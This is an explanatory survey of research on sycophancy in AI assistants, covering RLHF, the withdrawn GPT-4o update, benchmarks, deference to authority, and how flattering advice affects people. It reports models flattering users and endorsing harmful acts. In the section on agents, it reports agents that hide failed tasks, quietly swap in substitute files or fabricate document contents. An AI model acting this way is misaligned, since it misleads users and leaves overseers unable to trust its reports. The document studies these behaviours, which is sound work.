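Preference training starts with a model that can already hold a conversation. In a typical version:

1. The model writes two answers to the same prompt.
2. A human rater picks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these choices.
3. The developers fit a second model, the reward model, which scores answers so that the gaps between scores match how often raters preferred one answer to another.
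4. They train the original model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving away from its starting behaviour.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse what this process does to a bias in the raters' choices. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technical name for this kind of training.) Reward models commonly use this formula:

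chance that raters prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose a user shares a weak business plan, and the model can either flatter the user or point out the flaw. If raters pick the flattering answer 60 per cent of the time, its score is higher by ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41. Training that perfectly balances the score against the penalty then gives:

new odds of flattery = old odds × e^(score gap ÷ penalty weight)

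If the two answers were equally likely before training and the penalty weight is 0.1, the odds against the honest answer become about 58 to 1. Raters chose the honest answer 40 per cent of the time, but the trained model gives it less than 2 per cent of the time.

| Penalty weight | Odds of flattery after training | Share of answers that flatter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
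| 0.1 | 58 to 1 | 98% |

With a weight of 1, the model reproduces the raters' split. With a weaker penalty, it exaggerates the majority's preference.

The result also depends on how often the starting model flattered users. If it did so in 1 of 100 answers, the same training with a weight of 0.1 would raise that to about 37 in 100, and if it did so in 1 of 1,000, to about 5 in 100. Preference training should therefore do the most damage where the starting model was about as likely to agree with users as to correct them.

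If raters had picked the honest answer 60 per cent of the time, the odds would have moved 58 to 1 in favour of honesty. To test whether real reward models score agreement above correction, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. When they selected the highest-scoring of several answers, agreement became more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

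In principle, a developer could cancel the effect by subtracting points from answers that endorse a user's mistake. In the business plan example, subtracting 0.41 would restore even odds. The developer would have to detect such answers reliably during training, which is difficult when a model agrees by leaving something out.

### What raters prefer

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) provided the best-known early evidence in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and found that the assistants tended to praise a poem or argument more when the user claimed to like it. When users questioned a correct answer, Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions.

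The researchers then examined 15,000 pairs of answers that human raters had compared. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which answer won, though raters also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. But with a penalty weight of 0.1, training on even a 56 per cent preference would move a model from even odds of giving the preferred answer to odds of about 11 to 1.

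Raters can also reward a sycophantic answer because they believe it. Sharma and colleagues showed crowdworkers a user's misconception with two replies, one that agreed convincingly and one that explained the error. The crowdworkers were judging replies to someone else, so neither reply flattered them, and they couldn't look anything up. They usually preferred the correction, but less often when the misconception was more plausible.

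The effects on finished models were mixed. Claude 2 became more likely to repeat users' errors as Anthropic trained it with a reward model. It repeated them less often when the researchers instead used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers. Claude 2 was already somewhat sycophantic before this stage, so earlier training probably contributed.

Agreement isn't a fault when the user is right, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues checked whether users' claims deserved agreement in three sets of human ratings (*From Preference Data to Personalization*, 2026). The table's first column of figures excludes pairs of equally agreeable answers. The other columns show, in percentage points, how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

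| Ratings | Choices won by the more agreeable answer | Margin when a factual claim was right | Margin when a moral claim was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | 59% | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (users of a public website) | 59% | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | 52% | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Sixty per cent is a realistic figure for how often raters choose the more agreeable answer, but much of that agreement was appropriate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that if most users in the ratings are right, a model might learn that agreeing earns better ratings without learning to check whether the user is right.

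Shapira and colleagues suspect that sycophancy is worse when people rate answers to their own prompts, because the raters may share the misconception in the prompt. Chatbot Arena collects ratings this way, and it has by far the largest margin of the three datasets for mistaken moral claims. This is only weak support, because the datasets also differ in their questions and raters.

Developers increasingly use AI models as raters too, and instructions that sound harmless can lead them to reward sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write scoring rules for values such as supportiveness. Its rules for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers chose 20 values they expected to encourage sycophancy and trained a small model on rules that promoted either one of these values or its opposite. On average,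 the model agreed inappropriately in 39.9 per cent of answers when the rules promoted the value and 36.9 per cent when they promoted its opposite. Values picked at random increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

Users can rate answers to their own questions with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what happened when the company gave those ratings a larger role in training GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time.

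OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually, including a new reward based on the thumbs ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Stored memories of earlier conversations also made the problem worse in some cases. In an earlier notice, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It published no experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs ratings, so its explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

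Some of OpenAI's expert testers warned the company that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no test for sycophancy in its release process, its other tests looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. It released the update despite the warning and later called that "the wrong call". The testers' criticism was vague, which made it easy to disregard when figures showed that users were pleased.

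OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, even when trial users like the model.

### OpenAI's rules on candour

The withdrawn update broke OpenAI's own rules. The company publishes a Model Spec describing how it wants its models to behave, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the document had a section on avoiding sycophancy.

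OpenAI has since revised the document several times. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* states that an August 2026 revision clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The current version, dated 29 October 2026, organises the guidance around five values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The two most relevant to candour are "honesty and transparency" and "human agency". Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the first as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, and the second as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A model that noticed a business plan double-counted revenue but praised the plan anyway would violate both values.

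Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compares the new version of the spec with the old one and finds them similar in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A difficult case for candour might be a user who asks for praise of a first novel they have already sent to publishers.

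### Measuring sycophancy

Some tests count how often a model abandons a correct answer. Others look for the gentler kinds of deference that people show one another. ELEPHANT, a set of tests by Myra Cheng and colleagues, covers what they call social sycophancy, which means protecting a user's self-image when the user deserves criticism. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, describe its four dimensions:

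- Validation means affirming the user's feelings or behaviour, for example by telling a jealous husband that his feelings are natural.
- Indirectness means softening criticism or advice. One model told a user who had mocked her boyfriend that she was in the right, then added a "tiny" warning that she might not be.
- Framing means accepting the user's description of the situation. A user who resents a friend for staying close to her ex-boyfriend might hear that the friend has broken an unspoken code.
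- Moral sycophancy means siding with whoever is asking. In one case, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner. The model clears the teenager of blame, then clears the mother when she tells the story.

The stories come from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. For the first three dimensions, Klem and Peters used 1,000 posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be at fault, and an AI model decided whether each reply showed the behaviour. For moral sycophancy, they used 1,000 conflicts told from both sides and counted how often a model cleared both people.

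These measures can count reasonable answers as failures. Klem and Peters acknowledge that comforting someone or phrasing criticism gently may be good advice. The moral test also allowed only two verdicts, so a model that blamed neither the mother nor the teenager had to clear both. Different tests can also reverse the ranking of models. Gemini was the most sycophantic model in SycEval, a test of factual agreement, but the least sycophantic in an earlier study using ELEPHANT.

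### How sycophantic recent models are

Klem and Peters tested four assistants through their consumer apps and the interfaces developers use. The table shows the share of sycophantic results across all four dimensions.

| Model | Consumer app | Developer interface |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |

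Three of the four assistants were more sycophantic in the app than through the developer interface, perhaps because companies give their apps extra instructions to be warm. A review cited by Klem and Peters found that 96 per cent of 113 sycophancy studies mainly used the developer interface. Published results may therefore understate how much sycophancy most users encounter.

Some models are much less sycophantic when tested on claims that clearly deserve a challenge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models about 3,300 messages designed to tempt them into agreeing. When the models had no information about the user, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2 per cent for the best model to 48 per cent for the worst. Evidently, an AI assistant doesn't have to be sycophantic.

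How often an assistant is sycophantic also depends on the topic. The programmer Simon Willison quotes an Anthropic analysis, published by May 2026, of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. Claude was sycophantic in 38 per cent of those about spirituality and 25 per cent of those about relationships. Anthropic described these two topics as exceptions.

Open flattery has declined since GPT-4o. Kirgis and colleagues, cited by Klem and Peters, rated the intensity of sycophancy, mainly overt praise, in long conversations. GPT-4o averaged 1.66 in the app and 1.98 through the developer interface, while its successor GPT-5 averaged just under 0.8 in both. ChatGPT-5.3's high score on ELEPHANT is consistent with this decline, because a model can praise users less and still soften its criticism.

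OpenAI was still working on the problem in late 2026. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, on 29 October it made GPT-6 less flattering for ChatGPT users on the free or cheaper Go plan. It did not change the main GPT-6 model on the more expensive Plus and Pro plans. The notes don't include a reason, and the main model may already have flattered users less. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November, so the models Klem and Peters tested are no longer the newest.

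### An assistant compared with a subordinate

In Prendergast's model of yes-men, an employee earns more by matching the boss's opinion. Preference training similarly rewards an AI model for pleasing whoever judges its answers. But the employee depends on a particular boss, while an assistant has no career to protect and its raters are usually not the person it is talking to. The same model answers a chief executive and a trainee, and neither can promote it.

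This kind of training should therefore make AI assistants tend to agree with users of any rank, the way employees tend to agree with their boss.

However, an assistant can adapt to the person using it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points when they put a short profile of the user directly before the message. The increase ranged from 0.3 to 21.4 points across all 14 models. Somebody else's profile made little difference. Like the boss in the yes-men model, users can withhold their opinion until they have an answer, but a stored profile may already reveal it.

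Users can also discourage correction by their manner, much as the surgeon did with the medical students. When the models had no profile of the user, they agreed inappropriately with 34 per cent of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14 per cent from users who seemed very open to it.

In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) found little sign that models defer more to users of higher rank, although models learn from text by people who defer to professors and bosses, and raters may like answers that do the same. They asked 14 freely downloadable models about 42,000 factual questions, with or without a user's suggested answer. Every model did worse when the suggestion was wrong, but accuracy varied by at most 2 percentage points depending on whether the user claimed to be an expert in the subject, an expert in something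 else or no expert at all. Telling the model "I will be evaluating your response" made just as little difference.

Presenting the opinion as shared had a much larger effect. When users wrote that "we" think the answer is X and asked what "we" think it is, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by 29 points, to 28 per cent. Some models may have taken this as a request to repeat the group's answer. The questions also had short, checkable answers, and a user's credentials could affect the answer more on a matter of judgement, such as whether a treatment plan is sensible.

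## Tests of how AI models respond to rank and authority

Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein found that users who claimed to be experts were hardly any better at persuading models of a wrong answer than users who didn't. In other experiments, models abandoned most of their correct answers when an expert disagreed. Differences in whose rank the prompt mentions explain much of this conflict. In some experiments the status cue, a statement in the prompt about someone's rank, profession or wealth, describes the user, and in others it describes another person whom the prompt quotes.

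### Users who say they are experts

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave seven small models multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects. Before each question, the user stated a wrong opinion, such as "I believe the right answer is B", without giving a reason. The models chose the user's answer 63.7 per cent of the time on average.

The researchers then had the user claim to be a beginner, fairly experienced or an expert in the subject. In six of the seven models, users who claimed to be experts got no more agreement than those who claimed to be beginners. The researchers also examined the internal activity of two models and found that it barely varied with the user's claimed expertise. They concluded that models respond to the user's opinion but not to the user's authority.

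The researchers also rewrote the prompts to attribute the opinion to someone else, such as "an expert in abstract algebra". On average, models agreed with the opinion 13.6 percentage points less often when the prompt said "they believe" than when it said "I believe". The table shows how often each model chose the wrong answer that the beginner or expert had suggested.

| Model | User is a beginner | User is an expert | Quoted person is a beginner | Quoted person is an expert |
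|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43% | 40% | 23% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 46% | 24% | 35% |
| Mistral 7B | 63% | 62% | 40% | 45% |
| OLMoE | 78% | 78% | 51% | 61% |
| OPT 6.7B | 65% | 64% | 43% | 43% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 51% | 58% | 46% | 48% |
| Falcon 7B | 91% | 88% | 77% | 71% |

The first four models, like AI assistants, had extra training to follow instructions. All four agreed more with a quoted expert than with a quoted beginner, by 6 to 11 points. The other three showed no consistent pattern. Wang and colleagues do not discuss this difference, which doesn't fit their conclusion well. At least some models seem to respond to rank when it belongs to someone other than the user.

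The user's own rank may matter so little because preference training tends to reward agreement with users of any rank. This can't be the whole explanation, because OPT and Falcon, which had no preference training, also agreed with the user much more than with a quoted person.

### Experts whom the prompt quotes

Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, found a much larger effect of rank. They gave three small models questions from American medical licensing exams, each followed by a wrong hint such as "A person who is Board-Certified Physician thinks the answer is B." They attributed the hint to a first-year medical student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a fully qualified physician.

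When the physician's hint was wrong, accuracy fell to 15 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, 29 per cent for Qwen3 8B and 34 per cent for Gemma 2 9B. The same hint from a first-year student had almost no effect. The size of the drop is unclear. The paper gives a starting accuracy of about 60 per cent, but it also describes the test as using only questions that the models had answered correctly without a hint, which should make the starting accuracy 100 per cent.

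Asking a model to explain its reasoning didn't reliably help. One question was about what a urine test would show in a diabetic patient who had gone three days without insulin. Gemma correctly worked out that bicarbonate would be low, but then chose the physician's answer, in which bicarbonate was high.

In *Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026), two of the same researchers and a colleague tested 11 models on questions in mathematics, law and medicine. This time the quoted person was sometimes right. Suggestions generally had more effect the higher the person's rank, improving the models' answers when correct and worsening them when wrong. Wrong suggestions from senior people could also make models more confident in their mistakes.

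The researchers recorded which answer letter each model favoured without letting it write anything first, so even models designed to reason at length could not do so. This may have understated some models' ability. Qwen2.5 14B, for example, answered only 30 per cent of the mathematics questions correctly without a hint, and did better even when a professor endorsed a wrong answer.

### When it makes sense to defer to an expert

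A model can reasonably give more weight to a physician than to a student, because experts are right more often. Finance directors may likewise be right more often than trainees. An experiment in which the expert is always wrong can measure the harm from deferring to experts but not the benefit.

The results for one small version of DeepSeek-R1 allow a rough comparison of the two. On the medical licensing questions, it was right 54.3 per cent of the time without help. A physician's correct suggestion raised this by 38.1 points and a wrong one lowered it by 35.6. The model therefore gains from hearing physicians who are right more than 48 per cent of the time (35.6 ÷ (38.1 + 35.6)). If physicians were right on 90 per cent of the questions, the model's accuracy would rise to about 85 per cent:

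54.3 + 0.9 × 38.1 − 0.1 × 35.6 = 85.0

The model would do even better if it copied the physician every time, but then it couldn't serve as a check on the physician. A physician who asks for a second opinion needs the model to assess the case independently first. If the model's answer also gives weight to the physician's reputation, the physician may mistake it for independent support.

According to the paper's table, a first-year student's suggestion lowered the model's accuracy by 1.9 points when the suggestion was wrong and by 12.7 points when it was right. The paper's text, however, describes the second effect as near zero. If the table is correct, the model may have treated a junior person's endorsement as a reason to doubt an answer. A hospital using such a model could miss good corrections from students as well as accept bad ones from senior doctors.

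Whether a model is sensible to defer also depends on how sure it was to begin with. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured this for seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, by asking each model the same question 50 or 100 times. They counted a model as certain if it always gave the same answer. They then had the model choose an answer, offered it a new one that was always wrong, and asked it to keep its answer or switch.

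When given a neutral suggestion, models changed their answers much more often if they had been uncertain. On economics questions, they changed an average of 10 per cent of their answers when certain and 38 per cent when uncertain. A test that doesn't measure certainty will therefore count some changes caused by ordinary doubt as flattery. A model can be certain in this sense and still be wrong, since it can give the same wrong answer a hundred times.

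The researchers repeated the test with either the user ("I believe the correct answer is...") or an authority endorsing the new answer. Models were generally more likely to switch when the authority endorsed it. Mistral and Qwen became more likely to switch even when they had been certain. For GPT-5.4, authority mainly changed how switching increased with uncertainty, which is easier to defend than switching despite certainty. The paper shows these effects as curves without giving the rates, so their size is hard to compare with results from other studies.

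Guo and colleagues describe this as an effect of the user's perceived expertise. But the authority in the prompt is someone other than the user, such as "the attending physician" or "a panel of senior economists", said to have just reviewed the question. Their result is therefore consistent with the other experiments on quoted experts and doesn't contradict the finding that users' own credentials hardly matter.

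### Why the experiments disagree

In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) directly compared the influence of users and outside sources. They gave eight models trivia questions and attributed the same wrong answer either to "the verified source" or to a user who said, "I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure". The table shows how many percentage points each change to the prompt added to the share of wrong answers in five of the models.

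| Model | Verified source gives wrong answer | Expert user gives wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | +79.6 | +0.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +79.3 | +20.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | +78.1 | +15.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | +34.5 | −3.1 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | −0.1 | −1.4 |

GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20 resisted mistaken users almost completely but often accepted the same mistakes from a supposedly verified source. Gemini-3.1-Pro resisted both. The other three models, Qwen3.5 and two versions of OLMo, responded to the user at least three quarters as strongly as to the source.

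"Pretty sure" sounds less certain than "verified", which might explain part of the gap. The researchers therefore ran a test on three models in which they kept the claim's wording the same and changed only the description of the speaker. The models still favoured the wrong answer 20 to 50 points more when it came from a verified expert source than when it came from the user. In five models, the researchers also kept the wrong answer the same and varied how authoritative the source sounded. A hedged suggestion always changed the fewest answers and a verified source the most.

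Deference to users and deference to quoted sources also seem to work partly separately inside a model. Kumar and Chopra removed the internal activity associated with a source's endorsement from three models. Agreement with wrong sources fell by 64 to 78 points, while agreement with wrong users fell much less or rose slightly. Training that stops a model from flattering its users may therefore leave it too likely to agree with the authorities they quote.

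Where the opinion appears in the prompt might matter too. In tests of Llama 3.1 8B, Wang and colleagues put the opinion before the question, and Joswin and colleagues put it afterwards. When Wang and colleagues quoted other people, the model's accuracy was 56 per cent with a beginner's wrong answer and 49 per cent with an expert's. In the study by Joswin and colleagues, a student's hint hardly affected accuracy, but a physician's cut it to 15 per cent. The two studies also used different questions, so order is only one possible reason for the larger effect of rank in the second.

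Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering*, found that reordering the prompt changed how often five small models deferred to a fictitious scholar by 2.6 to 9.9 points. They describe the reordering as moving the scholar's claim from the start of the prompt to the end. But their appendix lists the question first in both versions, so the comparison may only show the effect of putting the claim before or after the scholar's biography. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, rank mattered when the expert was someone else but not when the expert was the user. Order can't explain that difference, because the opinion came first in both cases.

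Nguyen and colleagues also compared models before and after the training that makes them follow instructions. With the same prompt, the original version of Llama 3.0 chose the scholar's wrong answer 34 per cent of the time and the trained version 67 per cent. For Llama 3.1, the figures were 50 and 76 per cent. This fits Wang and colleagues' table, in which only models with this training consistently preferred quoted experts to quoted beginners. Models may learn some of their deference to rank during this training.

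### Competence, command and wealth

The ranks in these experiments mostly reflect knowledge. They run from high-school pupil to professor, from law student to senior legal counsel, and from medical student to physician. Some also carry authority, since an attending physician supervises junior doctors, but no experiment varied authority while keeping knowledge the same. None used a chief executive, a government official or a rich person. The experiments therefore show that models can respond to signs of expertise, but not that they respond to power or wealth.

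A model that trusts a physician more than a student about whether a drug is safe may be reasoning well, because a physician's opinion is evidence about medicine. Wealth has no bearing on drug safety, so if the model also trusts a billionaire more than a student, it has probably picked up a human habit of deferring to rich people, or has treated wealth as a sign of general ability.

The forecast that uses last year's exchange rate would make a good test. The model could review the same forecast after reading that an intern, the chief executive or a wealthy investor had prepared it. Other prompts could describe the user in the same three ways. The correct rate is easy to look up and doesn't depend on anyone's rank, so the model should point out the error equally often and equally plainly in every version.

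The existing results suggest, though only by analogy, that a user who quotes the chief executive would affect an AI assistant's answers more than a user who is the chief executive. If so, an assistant could protect powerful people from criticism even if they never use it. An analyst who questions the exchange rate in a forecast might ask an assistant about it, mention that the chief executive wrote the forecast, and be told that the chief executive probably had a good reason. The analyst would then drop the objection before the chief executive heard it. The analyst could avoid this risk by leaving the author's name out of the question.

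### Feedback on students' work

Multiple-choice tests can't show whether a model softens its criticism or changes the subject. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) studied written comments instead, and found that people with low standing can get worse feedback. They had four models comment on the same 600 essays by American eighth-graders, and varied one sentence about the student. The models, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and two versions of Llama, are now old.

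When the prompt described the student as not meeting academic standards, the comments were curt and focused on errors. A typical comment was "This sentence is unclear and contains a spelling error." When the prompt described the student as exceeding the standards, the comments contained more praise and more ambitious suggestions, such as answering possible counterarguments. They also used softer words, such as "consider" and "might", while comments to students described as weaker were more likely to use "should" and "correct".

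Politeness theory would predict the softer wording for someone of higher rank. The feedback to the supposed high achievers also differed in content. They got advice about their ideas, which is more useful to a writer than a list of spelling mistakes. Counting blunt remarks would miss this difference and make it look as if the weaker students got better feedback.

When the prompt described students as learning English, the models focused on grammar and vocabulary and commented less on evidence and reasoning. Their comments to Hispanic students also emphasised correct English, though the prompt didn't mention those students' language skills. The models gave more praise and less constructive criticism to Black, Hispanic and Asian students, girls, and students with learning disabilities or little motivation. Harber found similar leniency among white undergraduates, and Tan and colleagues suggest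 that the models learned these patterns from human writing.

The researchers measured the differences by picking the 20 words most typical of the comments for each label and calculating how common those words were. They left out very common words and words about the essay topics.

| Label in the prompt | Share of typical words without a label | Share with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Does not meet academic standards | 10.6% | 13.0% |
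| English language learner | 4.9% | 8.7% |
| Learning disability | 3.3% | 6.6% |
| Unmotivated | 5.8% | 10.1% |
| Black | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| Hispanic | 1.7% | 3.7% |
| Asian | 2.4% | 3.9% |
| Female | 6.1% | 6.7% |

Words typical of comments to low achievers made up 6.4 per cent of the words in comments to high achievers, about half their share in comments to low achievers. The researchers chose these words from the same comments in which they counted them, so the direction of the difference is partly built into the measure. The measure also doesn't show how many of an essay's faults the models pointed out. A stronger test would check whether each comment identified a known weakness in the argument.

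Some of the adaptation may be good teaching, since the prompt asked for feedback that would "best address the student's needs" and a student learning English may well need help with grammar. Giving that help instead of comments on the argument is harder to defend, as is assuming that a Hispanic student needs help with grammar. Teachers can easily trigger the problem when they tell the software about a pupil to be helpful. The effects were smaller and less consistent when the researchers gave only a student's name.

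Studies of gender and tone have had mixed results. Tan and colleagues found that comments to girls used more affectionate language and more tentative words, such as "may". In *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2026) studied feedback from six models, including GPT-5 mini. The feedback was more controlling and left the writer less choice when the prompt or essay suggested a female writer than when it suggested a male one. Only the GPT and Llama models changed their feedback when the prompt stated the writer's gender, but all six did when gendered words inside the essay were changed.

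### Apps and developer access

A user's technical skill can also affect how much flattery they get, even when the model knows nothing about them. Klem and Peters found that most of the assistants they tested were more sycophantic in their apps than through the developer interface. They worry that this could create a two-tier system in which people with technical knowledge and money get franker answers than the general public.

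The largest gaps between the app and the developer interface involved the kinds of criticism that people most easily lose. Claude softened its criticism or advice 31 percentage points more often in the app. ChatGPT accepted the user's description of a situation 30 points more often in the app, and sided with both people in the same quarrel 24 points more often. DeepSeek sided with both people less often in the app, in 43 per cent of cases compared with 82 per cent through the developer interface.

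The researchers asked for each app response three times in separate conversations, and nearly all their conclusions were the same whichever set they used. They could not identify which feature of the apps caused the differences. The differences may not last, because companies can change an app's instructions at any time.

Technical skill doesn't follow rank in an organisation. A chief executive who types a question into the ChatGPT app may get a softer answer than a junior programmer who sends the same question through the developer interface. If apps generally flatter more, franker answers go to people who can write a few lines of code, or whose employer has built its own tool and tested it for candour.

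### AI agents that report to people

AI agents can carry out a task in many steps, such as finding files and running programs, and then report to the user who assigned it, somewhat like a subordinate reporting to a boss. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, tested whether agents admit it when they can't do what the user asked. The researchers cite Athanassiades's early work on how employees distort what they tell their superiors.

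Researchers gave 200 tasks in areas such as medicine, law and economics to agents based on 11 models. The instructions were ordinary and never encouraged dishonesty, but the researchers had arranged for something to go wrong. In one type of task, the agent had to answer a question from a file that it had no working tool to open, and the honest response was to tell the user that it couldn't open the file.

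When the agents couldn't open a file they needed, GPT-4.1 did best, but it still gave an answer without mentioning the problem 27.5 per cent of the time. Kimi-k2 did so 97.5 per cent of the time. The agents guessed or made up plausible results. They reported problems even less often when they could open the file but it lacked the information they needed.

In another type of task, the researchers left a readable file with a similar name next to the one the agent couldn't open. Agents based on GLM-4.5 used the substitute without telling the user 90 per cent of the time. When agents had to download a document and couldn't, some created a file with made-up contents and presented it as the original. The researchers point out that in a hospital this could mean fabricated patient records.

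These percentages apply only when something has gone wrong. Suppose an agent writes a report on each of 1,000 files but can't open 50 of them. At GPT-4.1's rate, it would hide the failure in about 14 reports, and at Kimi-k2's rate in about 49. The user would have no obvious way to tell these from the 950 reports on files it could open.

The comparison with employees who hide bad news is useful but limited, because the researchers define upward deception as any report that makes an unsuccessful task look successful, whether or not the agent intended to deceive. An employee may hide a failure for fear of losing a promotion, while an agent might do so because its training rewarded answers that looked complete or because it followed the instructions too literally. Agents hid more failures when they had to answer in a strict format, such as multiple choice, which makes it hard to report that a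 file wouldn't open. Telling them to be honest about problems helped only a little.

The agents were hiding their own failures, not faults in the boss's work, like the engineer who reports a late project as on schedule. The main tests didn't vary the user's rank, so they can't show whether agents would be franker with an intern than with a chief executive. But they do show that someone who replaces cautious employees with AI agents may still not hear bad news.

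The researchers could identify the false reports because they had disabled the tools themselves. A user normally sees only the final report, and would have to check the activity record to find out that the agent never opened the file.

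## What deferential AI does to the people it advises

Flattery from an AI assistant does little harm if its users don't believe it. Testing whether they do requires experiments on people as well as on models, and two large studies from 2026 seem to disagree. In one, sycophantic advice about quarrels left people more convinced that they were in the right. In the other, sycophantic advice about economic decisions moved people away from their initial inclinations.

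### Advice about quarrels

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 models endorsed something a user had done or planned to do. They counted only answers that clearly approved or disapproved. On 3,027 general requests for advice, human advisers approved 39 per cent of the time and the models about 87 per cent. On 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time. They endorsed 47 per cent of the harmful acts in a third set, which included lies and a forged signature.

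The paper's headline figure is that AI affirmed users "49% more often than humans". This is the average of three differences of 48, 51 and 47 percentage points. Where the human rate was 39 per cent, the AI rate was 87 per cent, whereas a relative increase of 49 per cent would have made it about 58. The size of the gap also depends on the choice of posts, since the human rate for the Reddit posts is zero only because the researchers picked posts that the forum had condemned.

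The Decoder describes one case from the study, in which someone hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular answer on Reddit was that the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined having behaved badly in a quarrel and read a reply that approved or disapproved of their behavior. In the third, participants discussed a real quarrel of their own for eight turns with a model set to approve or disapprove. The approving model endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored on seven-point scales after approval than after disapproval.

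| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, reply in a warm or machine-like style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the quarrel. Three quarters of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with half of those who had received approving ones. The approving replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain the difference.

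When the researchers told participants that an AI had written a reply, participants trusted it less and thought it was worse, but it influenced their judgement of the quarrel just as much.

The experiments don't show how people would have rated themselves without advice. In the live chat, people rated how right they were at about 5.2 after talking to an approving model and 4.2 after talking to a disapproving one. If they would have said 5.2 without talking to anyone, the approving model had no effect and the disapproving one lowered their ratings. Cheng and colleagues considered adding neutral replies, but found that readers often took these as approval.

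### Thirty decisions with and without AI

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included the missing comparison. Each of 1,510 Americans made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger, how to divide money between savings and shares, or how much tax someone owes. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then either decided straight away or talked to an AI assistant for a few minutes first. Some talked to an ordinary assistant, and others to one instructed to help them feel confident about their leaning.

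The ordinary assistant was sycophantic by the study's main measure, because 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. On average, people still moved away from their leaning. Without AI, the choices of people with opposite leanings were 1.03 standard deviations apart. After a chat with the ordinary assistant, they were about 0.81 apart, a drop of about a fifth. Where there was a right answer, people also got slightly closer to it. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82 per cent had predicted that the assistant would drive people further apart.

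Of the considerations the second assistant raised, 77 per cent supported the user's side, and people who talked to it ended up about as far apart as people who had talked to nobody. The extra sycophancy cancelled the benefit of the advice but didn't make the advice harmful overall.

Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models. Nearly three quarters of them were less sycophantic than the ordinary assistant, and none was as sycophantic as the second assistant.

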